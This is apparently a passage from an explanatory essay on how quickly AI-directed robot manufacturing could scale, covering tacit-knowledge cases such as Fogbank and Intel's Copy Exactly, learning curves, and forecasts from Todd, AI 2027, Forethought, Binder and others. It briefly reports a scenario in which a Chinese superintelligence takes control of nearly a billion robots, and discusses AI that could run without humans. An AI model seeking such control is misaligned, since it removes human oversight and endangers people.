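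The United States later had trouble remaking Fogbank, a secret material used in some of its warheads. The government stopped making it around 1990 and dismantled the factory, then decided in 2000 to start again. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood production had retired or left. The agency thought it would need two years of test production to relearn the process, but the new plant opened about a year late. In March 2007 the agency found problems with the final batches, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. The delay cost $69 million, including $22 million to fix production and $23 million to develop a substitute.

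The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* relays an explanation from a Los Alamos journal. Engineers reconstructed the process from historical records, but their Fogbank was purer than the original, and the warheads needed an impurity in the original. According to Historic Mysteries, a popular history site, modern methods of cleaning the ingredients had removed the substance that produced this impurity. If the original workers didn't know the impurity mattered, even long interviews with them might not have revealed it. The agency recovered the process through years of technical work, with help from its laboratories and private companies.

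In the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA says that it never lost the recipe and that retirements merely complicated building a new plant. The Center itself argued that poor planning and management mattered at least as much as lost skills. The GAO partly agrees, because the delay in opening the plant almost exactly matched the delay to the warheads. So Fogbank is good evidence that a written process can omit something essential, but weaker evidence of how much delay the omission caused.

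### Copying a whole factory

The chipmaker Intel found a way to transfer unwritten knowledge without first working out what it was. Its engineers used to adjust each new factory as they saw fit. According to *The Evolution of Intel's Copy EXACTLY! Technology Transfer Method* (McDonald), each factory at that time repeated the same learning process and took about a year to match the original factory's yield, the share of chips that work. A review, *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output* (Gasser, 1998), found that engineers' uncontrolled improvements could limit output while a new process was moving into production.

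Intel deals with unwritten knowledge by making its factories copies of each other. In a talk published as STVP's *Copy Exactly* (2024), a speaker from the company says that its factories share the same equipment and recipe, and even the same paint, tiles and air conditioning. The policy annoys engineers who want to tune their own plant, but it works even if nobody knows which details matter, because a complete copy includes them all.

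This would suit an AI that wanted to build 20 identical robot factories. It needs one good factory to copy, though, and suppliers that can provide the same machines 20 times over. People have often had to move too. When the battery maker A123 Systems copied its South Korean operations on a larger scale in the United States, a team of South Korean engineers helped, according to the encyclopaedia article *Copy Exactly!*

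The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC also relied on visiting experts for its first modern plant in Arizona. In July 2023 its chairman, Mark Liu, postponed production from 2024 to 2025. He said that too few local workers had the expertise to install equipment in a chip factory, and that TSMC was sending experienced technicians from Taiwan to train them. Local unions disputed this explanation for the delay. By October 2024, Rick Cassidy, the head of TSMC's American division, had said that the plant's early yield was about four percentage points higher than that of comparable plants in Taiwan. Volume production began at the end of that year.

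### The argument against a fast AI-directed scale-up

Robot factories and their suppliers also use processes that nobody has fully described, so an AI directing them would miss details, as the laser builders did. It would have to learn those details from people who know them or rediscover them by trial, which takes materials and time. There may not be many people who know them. The most experienced British laser laboratory became harder to reach as enquiries piled up.

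A large build-up would run into this problem in many places at once. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require a much larger supply of at least seven kinds of part. If, for illustration, each of the seven industries had an independent 80% chance of expanding on schedule, the chance that all seven would do so would be only 0.8⁷ ≈ 21%. If a capable AI raised each industry's chance to 95%, the combined chance would be 0.95⁷ ≈ 70%.

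But most of the delays in these cases were too short to refute a claim about "a few years". Intel's factories took about a year to catch up, and TSMC's delay was about a year or less. The sapphire measurement took 20 years, but it was a specialised experiment, and no company or government urgently needed the answer. The cases are also probably worse than average, because sociologists and journalists have more reason to write about a transfer that failed than about a factory that opened on time.

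Binder and others have offered several replies to the argument, and each would have helped in different cases.

| Case | What was missing | What supplied it | What would have helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEA laser | Which details of the layout mattered | Visits, calls and new staff | Photographs, and an AI that questioned every laboratory |
| Sapphire | How to hang the crystal without losing energy | Weeks of work beside an expert | Cameras and sensors on the expert's set-up |
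| Soviet and British bombs | The engineering skills of a large organisation | Years of redevelopment | Copies of an AI that had done the original work |
| Fogbank | An impurity that the process had to leave in | Technical investigation | Complete records of the original ingredients |
| Intel's factories | Which local changes lowered the yield | Copying everything | Copies of the AI running the first factory |
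| TSMC in Arizona | Workers who could install the equipment | Technicians from Taiwan | AI guidance for local workers |

Binder's first reply is that remote workers need tacit knowledge too, so an AI that could do every remote job would have to be good at acquiring it. This fits the laser case well, since an AI could have telephoned every laboratory that had a working laser, compared their answers, and discovered that one was using banister rail. It would have learned much less about Fogbank by telephone, because the experts were gone and may never have known what made their process work.

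He also suspects that the argument overestimates how much know-how is missing from the text and video that AI systems learn from, though he doesn't defend this in detail. One good photograph of a working laser would have shown where the capacitor went. But the weapons programmes were secret, chipmakers guard their processes, and manufacturers of precision gearboxes have little reason to publish theirs. An AI would probably need access to a company's internal records, so this reply is stronger for an AI working inside the leading manufacturer than for one competing with it.

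His best reply is that developers can copy an AI as many times as they need once it has learned something. An AI that had run the original Fogbank plant would not have retired, and one that had run a chip factory in Taiwan could have started work in Arizona the same day. But copying can't help with the first factory of its kind, such as Tesla's Optimus line. Copies can also inherit mistakes. In the SEAR experiments, later sessions inherited mistakes from one faulty checking program.

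Other people hope to use sensors and cameras, which can record things workers don't notice themselves doing. These would have been most useful at the old Fogbank plant, if someone had installed them in the 1980s and analysed the ingredients of every batch. But it is hard to know which measurements matter. Suppose a factory records 1,000 variables and compares good batches with bad ones, accepting the usual 5% risk of a false alarm for each variable. Even if none has any effect, about 50 will seem to. The AI then has to change the likely ones and see what happens.

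AI could also guide inexperienced workers through a job step by step, which some forecasters treat as an early stage of a robot build-up. Such guidance might have eased TSMC's shortage of installers, since Taiwan already had experts who could do the work, but it would not have helped the laser builders unless the AI already knew about the capacitor lead.

Robot experiments in 2026 show that AI agents can find unwritten details by trial when the trials are quick. The agents in ENPIRE could try 86 ideas in about three hours because the robot could detect immediately whether an attempt had worked. A chip spends weeks or months in a factory before anyone can test it fully, and a gearbox may take as long to wear out. If each trial took a month, 86 trials in a row would take more than seven years. Running 20 at a time would cut that to five months, but the agents could then learn from earlier results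 only four times.

### Learning curves

Manufacturers acquire much of their unwritten knowledge by making things, which is one reason why products get cheaper. Wright's law, after the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright, who described the pattern in aircraft production in 1936, holds that cost falls by a fixed share with each doubling of cumulative output, meaning the total number ever made. In symbols,

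C(N) = C₀ × (N/N₀)^(−b),

where C₀ is the cost when the total is N₀, and each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−b).

If a robot costs $100,000 when its manufacturer has made 1,000, and the cost falls 20% each time the total made doubles, it will cost $80,000 at 2,000 robots and $64,000 at 4,000. After ten doublings, at about a million robots, it will cost $100,000 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ $10,700.

The law describes a pattern without explaining it. Costs also fall because large factories buy materials more cheaply and because engineers redesign the product. Lower costs can also increase production, since a cheaper product sells more. An AI could therefore speed up some of the fall in costs without any production experience, for example by improving the design in simulation.

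In an online discussion of how fast robots could multiply, a forecaster and a reader disagreed about how a superintelligent AI would affect the learning curve. The forecaster supposed that the AI might learn ten times as much as people do from each robot it made. The cost of a robot would then drop suddenly when the AI took over. After that the curve would return to its usual slope, because people and AI alike would need to double their experience for each further 20% drop in cost.

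The reader thought that skill should make the slope itself steeper. Modern engineers can calculate how to build a rope bridge that holds on the first attempt, whereas earlier builders might have failed a thousand times first. People may also reach a point where more experience no longer helps them, while a more capable mind could keep improving. Firewood, for example, cost about the same for thousands of years until somebody mechanised logging.

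With the invented robot, the two views give these costs if an AI takes over at 1,000 robots:

| Robots made in total | People, 20% per doubling | AI that learns ten times as much per robot | AI with a steeper slope, 30% per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 2,000 | $80,000 | $46,200 | $70,000 |
| 4,000 | $64,000 | $33,100 | $49,000 |
| 1,024,000 | $10,700 | $5,100 | $2,800 |

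The one-time gain is worth more at first, but the steeper slope overtakes it at about 45,000 robots. The forecaster objected that a permanently steeper slope implies an ever-growing advantage, and he couldn't see why the advantage should keep growing. In this example, people would have to make about 65 million robots to reach the cost that the AI reaches with one million, and the ratio would increase with every further doubling. But he accepted that people might reach a limit before the AI did, and that the AI might find much better ways of organising development, as people did when they invented the scientific method. By the end they disagreed mostly about how large such gains would be, and neither had measurements from AI-run factories.

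The cases partly support both views. Someone who understood inductance could have fixed the laser after one failure, so a better reasoner can clearly learn more from each attempt. Fogbank is a reason not to expect too much from the first try, because the later engineers had better chemistry than their predecessors and it made their product worse.

The difference could matter a good deal for humanoids. If the price falls 20% each time cumulative output doubles, getting from 400,000 yuan, a typical Chinese price today, to Guotai Securities' limit of 160,000 takes about 4.1 doublings, or a 17-fold increase in cumulative output. If manufacturers have made roughly 70,000 humanoids by the end of 2026 and all learn from one another, they would reach that price after making about 1.2 million in total. With an AI that learned ten times as much from each robot, they would reach it after about 180,000.

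## Forecasts and scenarios of a fast robot buildout

Experience makes robots cheaper, but in the production estimates so far, people still design, staff and manage the factories. In the fastest forecasts, AI directs the building work, robots gradually replace the workers, and much of their output is more robots. One forecaster expects production to reach a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly everything. Another thinks it could take 20 years to get from a working prototype to a billion robots.

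### Doubling times and starting points

Forecasters often give the speed of such growth as a robot doubling time, the time in which the stock of robots, or of all automated physical labour, doubles. If growth is steady, yearly output doubles at the same pace. The world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, so reaching a billion a year would take

log₂(1,000,000,000 ÷ 16,000) ≈ 15.9 doublings.

| Yearly output at the start | Doublings to a billion | Doubling every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
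|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 15.9 | 8 years | 16 years | 32 years |
| 1 million | 10.0 | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 10 million | 6.6 | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 13 years |

The industry's starting size matters about as much as its growth rate. At one doubling a year, an industry that starts with 16,000 robots needs six years to reach a million, the capacity Tesla plans for a single production line. But a constant doubling time describes those early years poorly, because doubling is easiest when the industry is small.

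*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Forethought's research note about robots building robots, avoids this problem by counting all automated machinery, including robot arms, self-driving excavators and machine tools, and so does Binder. Humanoids can't reproduce by themselves. They need steel, motors and electricity, so a whole network of factories has to copy itself. Counting all this machinery makes the starting stock much larger and its recent growth much slower. Forethought says the number of robots in the world took six years to double most recently, while humanoid output has been doubling in about six months.

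Under the broader count, "one doubling a year" describes how fast an industrial economy could grow, so anyone who wants to know when robots will be fixing roofs still has to guess what share of that economy makes roofing robots.

### Converting car factories

The simplest way to skip the early doublings is to take over an industry that already exists. Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025), works out what the world's car factories could make if they switched to robots. He starts with weight:

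90 million cars × 1,500 kg = 135 billion kg a year

135 billion kg × 0.5 ÷ 80 kg per robot ≈ 840 million robots a year

The 0.5 is Todd's allowance for losses in the conversion, and he rounds the result to a billion. He thinks the conversion could take less than five years, because car companies began making planes and tanks within a few years in the Second World War. He calculates that if robot makers couldn't use car factories, output would take 17 years to reach a billion, starting from 10,000 and doubling every year. He guesses that with superintelligence, a build-up could be two to ten times as fast as past ones.

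Weight is a doubtful measure of how hard something is to make. By Denain and Rivière's figures, the world makes enough planetary reducers, a type of gearbox, for about 500,000 humanoids a year, so a billion humanoids would need 2,000 times that annual output. A car factory has floor space, presses and trained workers, but it doesn't make those gearboxes. One reader of Todd's essay argued that supplies of parts and materials, not factories, usually limit production. The reader also thought that robots, with their many tightly fitting joints, are much harder to make than electric cars, and expected the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years.

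Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, replied online that he agreed with Todd's five-year figure, even if people ran everything. He supposed that output might grow tenfold a year, which would raise it from 10,000 robots a year to a billion in five years. But he noted that American combat aircraft production grew about tenfold in the first year or two of the war and then only doubled each year, and Todd replied that nobody sustained tenfold growth for five years in that war. None of the wartime products in Denain and Rivière's comparison grew more than 4.65-fold a year. At that rate, going from 10,000 to a billion would take about seven and a half years.

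Kokotajlo guessed that with superintelligence in charge, the world would be making a billion humanoids a year within about a year. He imagined an AI that would study two decades of data from Tesla, Ford, SpaceX and others and produce a plan for refitting factories in a week. Carrying out the plan would take six months and bring production to a million robots a year. He argued that physical bottlenecks can't be as strict as people say, because SpaceX seems to move about five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin. That is a fair point about management, but SpaceX could grow quickly while its suppliers' industries stayed roughly the same size. A thousandfold increase in robots would require the suppliers to grow too.

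### The robots in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario about a fictional American AI company, with two endings. In the ending where the company slows down to make its AI safer, the AI is better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task by February 2028, and it designs new robots at superhuman speed. It still needs physical experiments, but far fewer than human roboticists would, because it has excellent simulators and data from robot fleets that companies such as Tesla have already built.

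The company then starts buying car factories. The United States makes about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of the factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. The story projects a million robots a month by mid-2028, counting humanoids, autonomous vehicles and assembly-line machines. By May the new robots match or exceed human dexterity in most kinds of movement and can make coffee in an unfamiliar house.

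In the other ending, nobody slows down, and output reaches a million robots a month at the end of 2028. The United States and China set up special economic zones where ordinary regulations don't apply. Displaced workers move there for high pay, and the AI tells them what to build through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. The zones use most of their new capacity to build more capacity. Their economy would double in about a year even without outside trade, and trade speeds this up. By late 2029 the zones are full of robots and factories, and governments create more of them around the world.

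Kokotajlo and colleagues support the one-year figure with a rough calculation about Tesla's Shanghai plant. It makes about 750,000 cars a year, which at two tonnes each weigh 1.5 million tonnes, and they estimate that the plant itself weighs well under a million tonnes. By that estimate, the plant produces more than its own weight in cars each year. But Tesla buys steel and many parts from other companies, whose plants would also have to be copied, so the calculation on its own makes copying look easier than it is.

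*AI 2027* also assumes that superintelligence would convert factories about five times as fast as people did in the Second World War, which it calls a reasonable guess but very uncertain. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, recalls in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that Ford's Willow Run plant was making a bomber an hour three years after the government asked for it. He is sceptical that an AI could do in one year what people in the 1940s did in three, though he admits he has only vague reasons to set against his colleagues' more detailed work.

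Tesla's conversion at Fremont suggests that the design and supply chain would be the hardest parts to speed up. Tesla plans to make a million robots a year there, or about 83,000 a month, close to the 100,000 a month that the scenario projects from a tenth of American car factories. The conversion was quick, but the line still lacks a final design and an established supply chain. An AI would therefore gain more by finalising the design and organising suppliers than by installing machines faster.

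The forecasts for when such AI will arrive have changed several times. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reports that Kokotajlo thought progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that the revised outlook put superintelligence at around 2034. But in April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a leading laboratory's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier still.

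All of these revisions concern when the AI arrives, and that date could move by six years without changing how quickly robots would follow. The AI Futures Project's July scenario, *AI 2040*, recommends that governments delay superintelligence until 2040 and forecasts it for 2030 if they don't. Even with the delay, the scenario's economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

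### Forethought's industrial explosion

Forethought divides the build-up into three stages. In the first, people do the physical work, following instructions from AI. In the second, robots and other machines replace them, and factories run without people. In the third, nanotechnology is used: extremely small machines build things faster because small objects take less time to make.

The first stage doesn't need any new robots. Forethought estimates the gain by multiplying three factors:

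2 (better workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12,

which it rounds to about ten. The first factor comes from studies in which a firm's best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as its average ones. The second comes from the finding that top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. The third supposes that office workers who lose their jobs to AI take up manual work. A post summarising *The Industrial Explosion* expects the tenfold gain within a few years.

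The factors probably overlap. A top firm is productive partly because it has better workers and machines, and doubling the number of builders helps less without more cranes. If better management only doubled output and extra workers raised it by half, the combined gain would still be sixfold (2 × 2 × 1.5).

For the second stage, Forethought estimates the first doubling time in two ways, both assuming today's physical technology and plentiful AI to run it. One compares what factories produce with what they are worth. American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note says billions, presumably by mistake, but the ratio is the same.) If all that value became new capital, the stock would double in

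5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years.

Forethought then assumes that running factories day and night would roughly offset the cost of robot labour and construction delays, and that AI could shorten the time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

The other method estimates how long a humanoid would take to earn the cost of building another. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock at twice the average worker's pace would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Forethought raises this estimate to one or two years because such fast growth would require building new factories in weeks, then lowers it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers.

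The result depends heavily on how good the robots are. UBTech's founder says today's humanoids are half as efficient as a person. A robot that worked at that pace around the clock would do the work of 1.5 people, worth $60,000 a year, and would take 20 months to pay for itself even before the adjustments. Forethought gives about one year in its note's main text, but at the end of the appendix it expects the first doublings to take "a few years". It also describes its methods as rough.

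Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper. Using data on how costs fall with experience in other industries, Forethought expects the stock to double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. With a first doubling time of one year and a middle value of three, the first three doublings would take a year each, the next three six months each, and so on:

3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32) ≈ 5.9 years.

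By then the stock would have doubled 18 times, growing about 260,000-fold, and the next doubling would take less than six days. With a value of five, the stock would need nearly ten years and a billionfold increase to start doubling that fast. That increase would bring it roughly to the limit Forethought calculates for the Earth, about 100 trillion humanoids running on 5% of the sunlight that reaches the planet.

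Forethought takes days or weeks as the lower limit on doubling time because animals can reproduce that fast. In good conditions, fruit fly populations double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. In the online discussion of Todd's estimate, one commenter reached a similar figure, five weeks, for small robots with the skill of a human machinist, because most manufacturing processes speed up as the machines shrink. These comparisons show that such speeds are physically possible, but not that anyone could make gearboxes or computer chips that quickly, since animals reproduce without building factories. Estimates of the final speeds are therefore much more speculative than the estimate for the first doubling, which uses figures from existing factories.

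### Binder's growth model

Binder reaches about the same first doubling time with much better data. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how his method works. Suppose a fully automated economy has robots, machines and buildings worth $1.5 trillion and produces $2 trillion of goods a year. It uses $0.8 trillion of them as materials and energy and $0.2 trillion to replace worn-out equipment. The remaining $1 trillion can become new equipment, so the economy grows at 1 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 67% a year. If it reinvests continuously, it doubles in

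ln 2 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 1.03 years.

The real calculation covers every industry in Binder's input-output tables, and a surplus of cement can't stand in for a shortage of motors. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which every industry can grow together. In a standard form of the calculation, this is the largest g for which some mix of outputs x satisfies

x = Ax + (d + g)Kx.

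Here A lists the goods each industry uses up per unit of output, K lists the equipment and buildings it needs, and d is the rate at which they wear out. In the equation, output must cover materials, repairs and expansion. Using the American tables, Binder finds a doubling time of roughly a year. Tables for other rich countries give similar results.

Today's economy grows much more slowly because extra factories would have no workers. People therefore consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces old equipment. If robots could do the work, nearly all output could go into expansion.

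Binder's result holds under several changes to his assumptions. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly affects it, since they are a small part of total output. Allowing for construction time gives a doubling time of well under two years. An economy that spent half its output on people would double every 20 months, and one that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years. Mining is about 1% of output, so scarcer ores would make little difference at first.

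In the model, the time a robot takes to pay for itself is a poor guide to how fast the economy grows. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. The economy still takes a year to double because robots are cheap compared with the factories, machine tools and power stations they need.

A one-year doubling time applies to an economy that is already automated, though, and Binder expects the start to be slower. His second model covers 71 industries and simulates the transition from today's economy. In it, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in the next two. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years. Prices of physical goods rise at first because investors compete for the same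 machines and builders. More people may also work in factories than before.

That transition is more useful than the headline figure for judging the claim, which is about the years after AGI arrives. A three-year delay could use up most of the time the claim allows. Binder calls a few years of delay in adopting AGI a "rounding error", since nobody knows whether AGI will come in 2030 or 2050. This is reasonable if the question is whether an industrial explosion will ever happen.

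The model's other main assumption is that robots can do all the necessary work from the start. Binder argues for this separately, through his count of tasks, and the growth calculation adds no evidence for it. If capable robot hands took five years to develop, the growth that the equations describe would start five years later.

### Slower forecasts

In their debate, Cotra and Lee discussed a much more demanding milestone, AI that could keep itself running and growing if every human died. Such AI would need mines, chip factories, power stations, and robots to run and repair them. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not to exist within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

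Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from the first prototype with all the important human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable robots. This implies doubling times similar to those in the other forecasts. If the buildout started from 70,000 robots, roughly the number of humanoids made so far, the total would have to double every 11 months to reach 100 million in ten years, or every 17 months to reach a billion in 20. The main difference is that Lee doesn't think the prototype exists yet, and he isn't sure when it will.

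Lee also worries about repairs. Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate if production was doubling every year and everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough. Lee accepted that manufacturing becomes predictable then, but said this wouldn't help if an elbow motor wore out after a week. The number of working robots settles at yearly output multiplied by each robot's lifespan in years. A factory that made a million robots a year would keep 3 million at work if they lasted three years, as Todd assumes, but only about 19,000 if they lasted a week.

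Lee has watched similar forecasts go wrong. Ten years ago Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly, and it was very hard to predict how long the remaining 1% would take. He expects companies to prefer simple, durable machines that do 95 to 99% of a job, with a person doing the rest. Cotra replied that in ten years AI systems will learn unfamiliar tasks much faster, and that companies have strong reasons to automate chip production in particular.

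Lee and Cotra partly agree about Forethought's first stage. Lee thinks AI could in theory run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything cost-effectively. But he thinks this would take tens of millions of people, while Cotra finds it plausible that thousands would be enough if they worked alongside millions of robots.

*A 2032 Takeoff Story*, by *AI 2027* contributor Romeo Dean, describes a world in which robots spread before AGI arrives. Better simulators give robots enough training data by 2028, and in late 2029 there are about 10,000 household robots in San Francisco and ten times as many in China. By early 2032 China has 200 million robots of all kinds and makes 100 million a year at about $2,000 each. The United States has 40 million, at $10,000 each. China had about 2 million industrial robots in 2024, so its stock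 would have to double about every 14 months to reach 200 million.

In Dean's story, AI takes over all the coding at AI companies only in January 2033. In one of the two endings, a Chinese superintelligence takes control of nearly a billion robots in late 2035, and their number then doubles every month. Dean wrote the story in three days and says the parts about robots rest mostly on intuition. He has since concluded that recordings of people, computer-built simulations and warehouses of practising robots are more plausible sources of data than the video-based simulators in his story.

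The scenario assumes slow progress in AI but fast progress in robotics. Even if it came true exactly, it would be weak evidence that human-level AI would quickly solve robotics. Superintelligence would have a huge robot workforce within months, but human engineers would have built most of it.

Epoch AI's researchers expect much slower growth in the economy as a whole. Their *AI in 2040* discusses a projection of 10% a year by 2035, a rate at which the economy would double in about seven years. One of them remarks that economists will find this far too high and people in AI will find it far too low. The projection isn't directly comparable with Binder's figure, because he measures physical output and thinks GDP would become misleading when prices collapse.

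### Where the forecasts disagree

Converting the forecasts to doubling times makes them easier to compare.

| Forecast | What grows | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's reply, with superintelligence | Humanoid output, 10,000 to a billion in one year | about 3 weeks |
| Todd, converted car factories | Humanoid output, 10,000 to a billion in five years | 3.6 months |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Economy of the special zones | about a year, less with trade |
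| Forethought | All automated machinery | about a year, later days or weeks |
| Binder | Output of an automated economy | about a year |
| Dean, before AGI | China's robots | about 14 months |
| Lee, after a prototype | Humanoids in use | 11 to 17 months |

Several forecasts give a doubling time of about a year, but they are not independent. Forethought thanks Binder for suggesting one of its two methods, and Kokotajlo and colleagues say they basically agree with an earlier Forethought report. The two shortest doubling times come from taking a guess about converting car factories and dividing it into doublings, so they describe growth that could not continue at that rate once the car factories had been converted.

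The disagreements matter to different degrees. Suppose, as an invented baseline, that the world is making a million capable robots a year when AGI arrives and that output doubles every year. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Assumption | Years from AGI to a billion robots a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 |
| Output at AGI is 10 million a year | 6.6 |
| AI halves the doubling time | 5 |
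| Growth accelerates as in Forethought's middle case | 5.4 |
| AI must first spend three years inventing better bodies | 13 |
| Regulation stretches the doubling time to 18 months | 15 |

The widest disagreement is probably over whether AI must first invent better robot bodies, because nobody knows how long that would take. In *AI 2027*, the new designs take months. Binder thinks existing hardware is nearly good enough, while Lee thinks it isn't close. Three years would be a modest delay in reaching a billion robots, but it would matter far more for predicting when the first robot plumber will arrive.

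The speedup from AI direction is easier to bound for construction, at least of factory buildings. An AI that brought ordinary Western builders up to the pace of Tesla's Shanghai plant would make construction about three times as fast. A fivefold speedup, as in *AI 2027*, would require building faster than the best human builders. Even that would help less if shortages of gearboxes or power stations were holding up the buildout.

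Binder argues that governments could delay robots but not stop them, because a country that allowed them would soon be far richer than its neighbours. If output doubled every year, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* raises the possibility that authoritarian states would have an advantage in a race to build robots, and might win it after losing the race to AGI. But the pressure to compete is weaker in homes and hospitals than in factories, and Todd expects some institutions to require that robots be safer than people, which could hold back demand for some years.

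The remaining disagreement is about whether the build-up starts before or after AGI. If AGI arrived in 2028, factories would probably be making a few hundred thousand humanoids a year. If it arrived in 2035, people might already have built an industry making tens of millions a year. So the later AGI arrives, the shorter the gap between AGI and large numbers of robots is likely to be, and the less of the work AI will have done.
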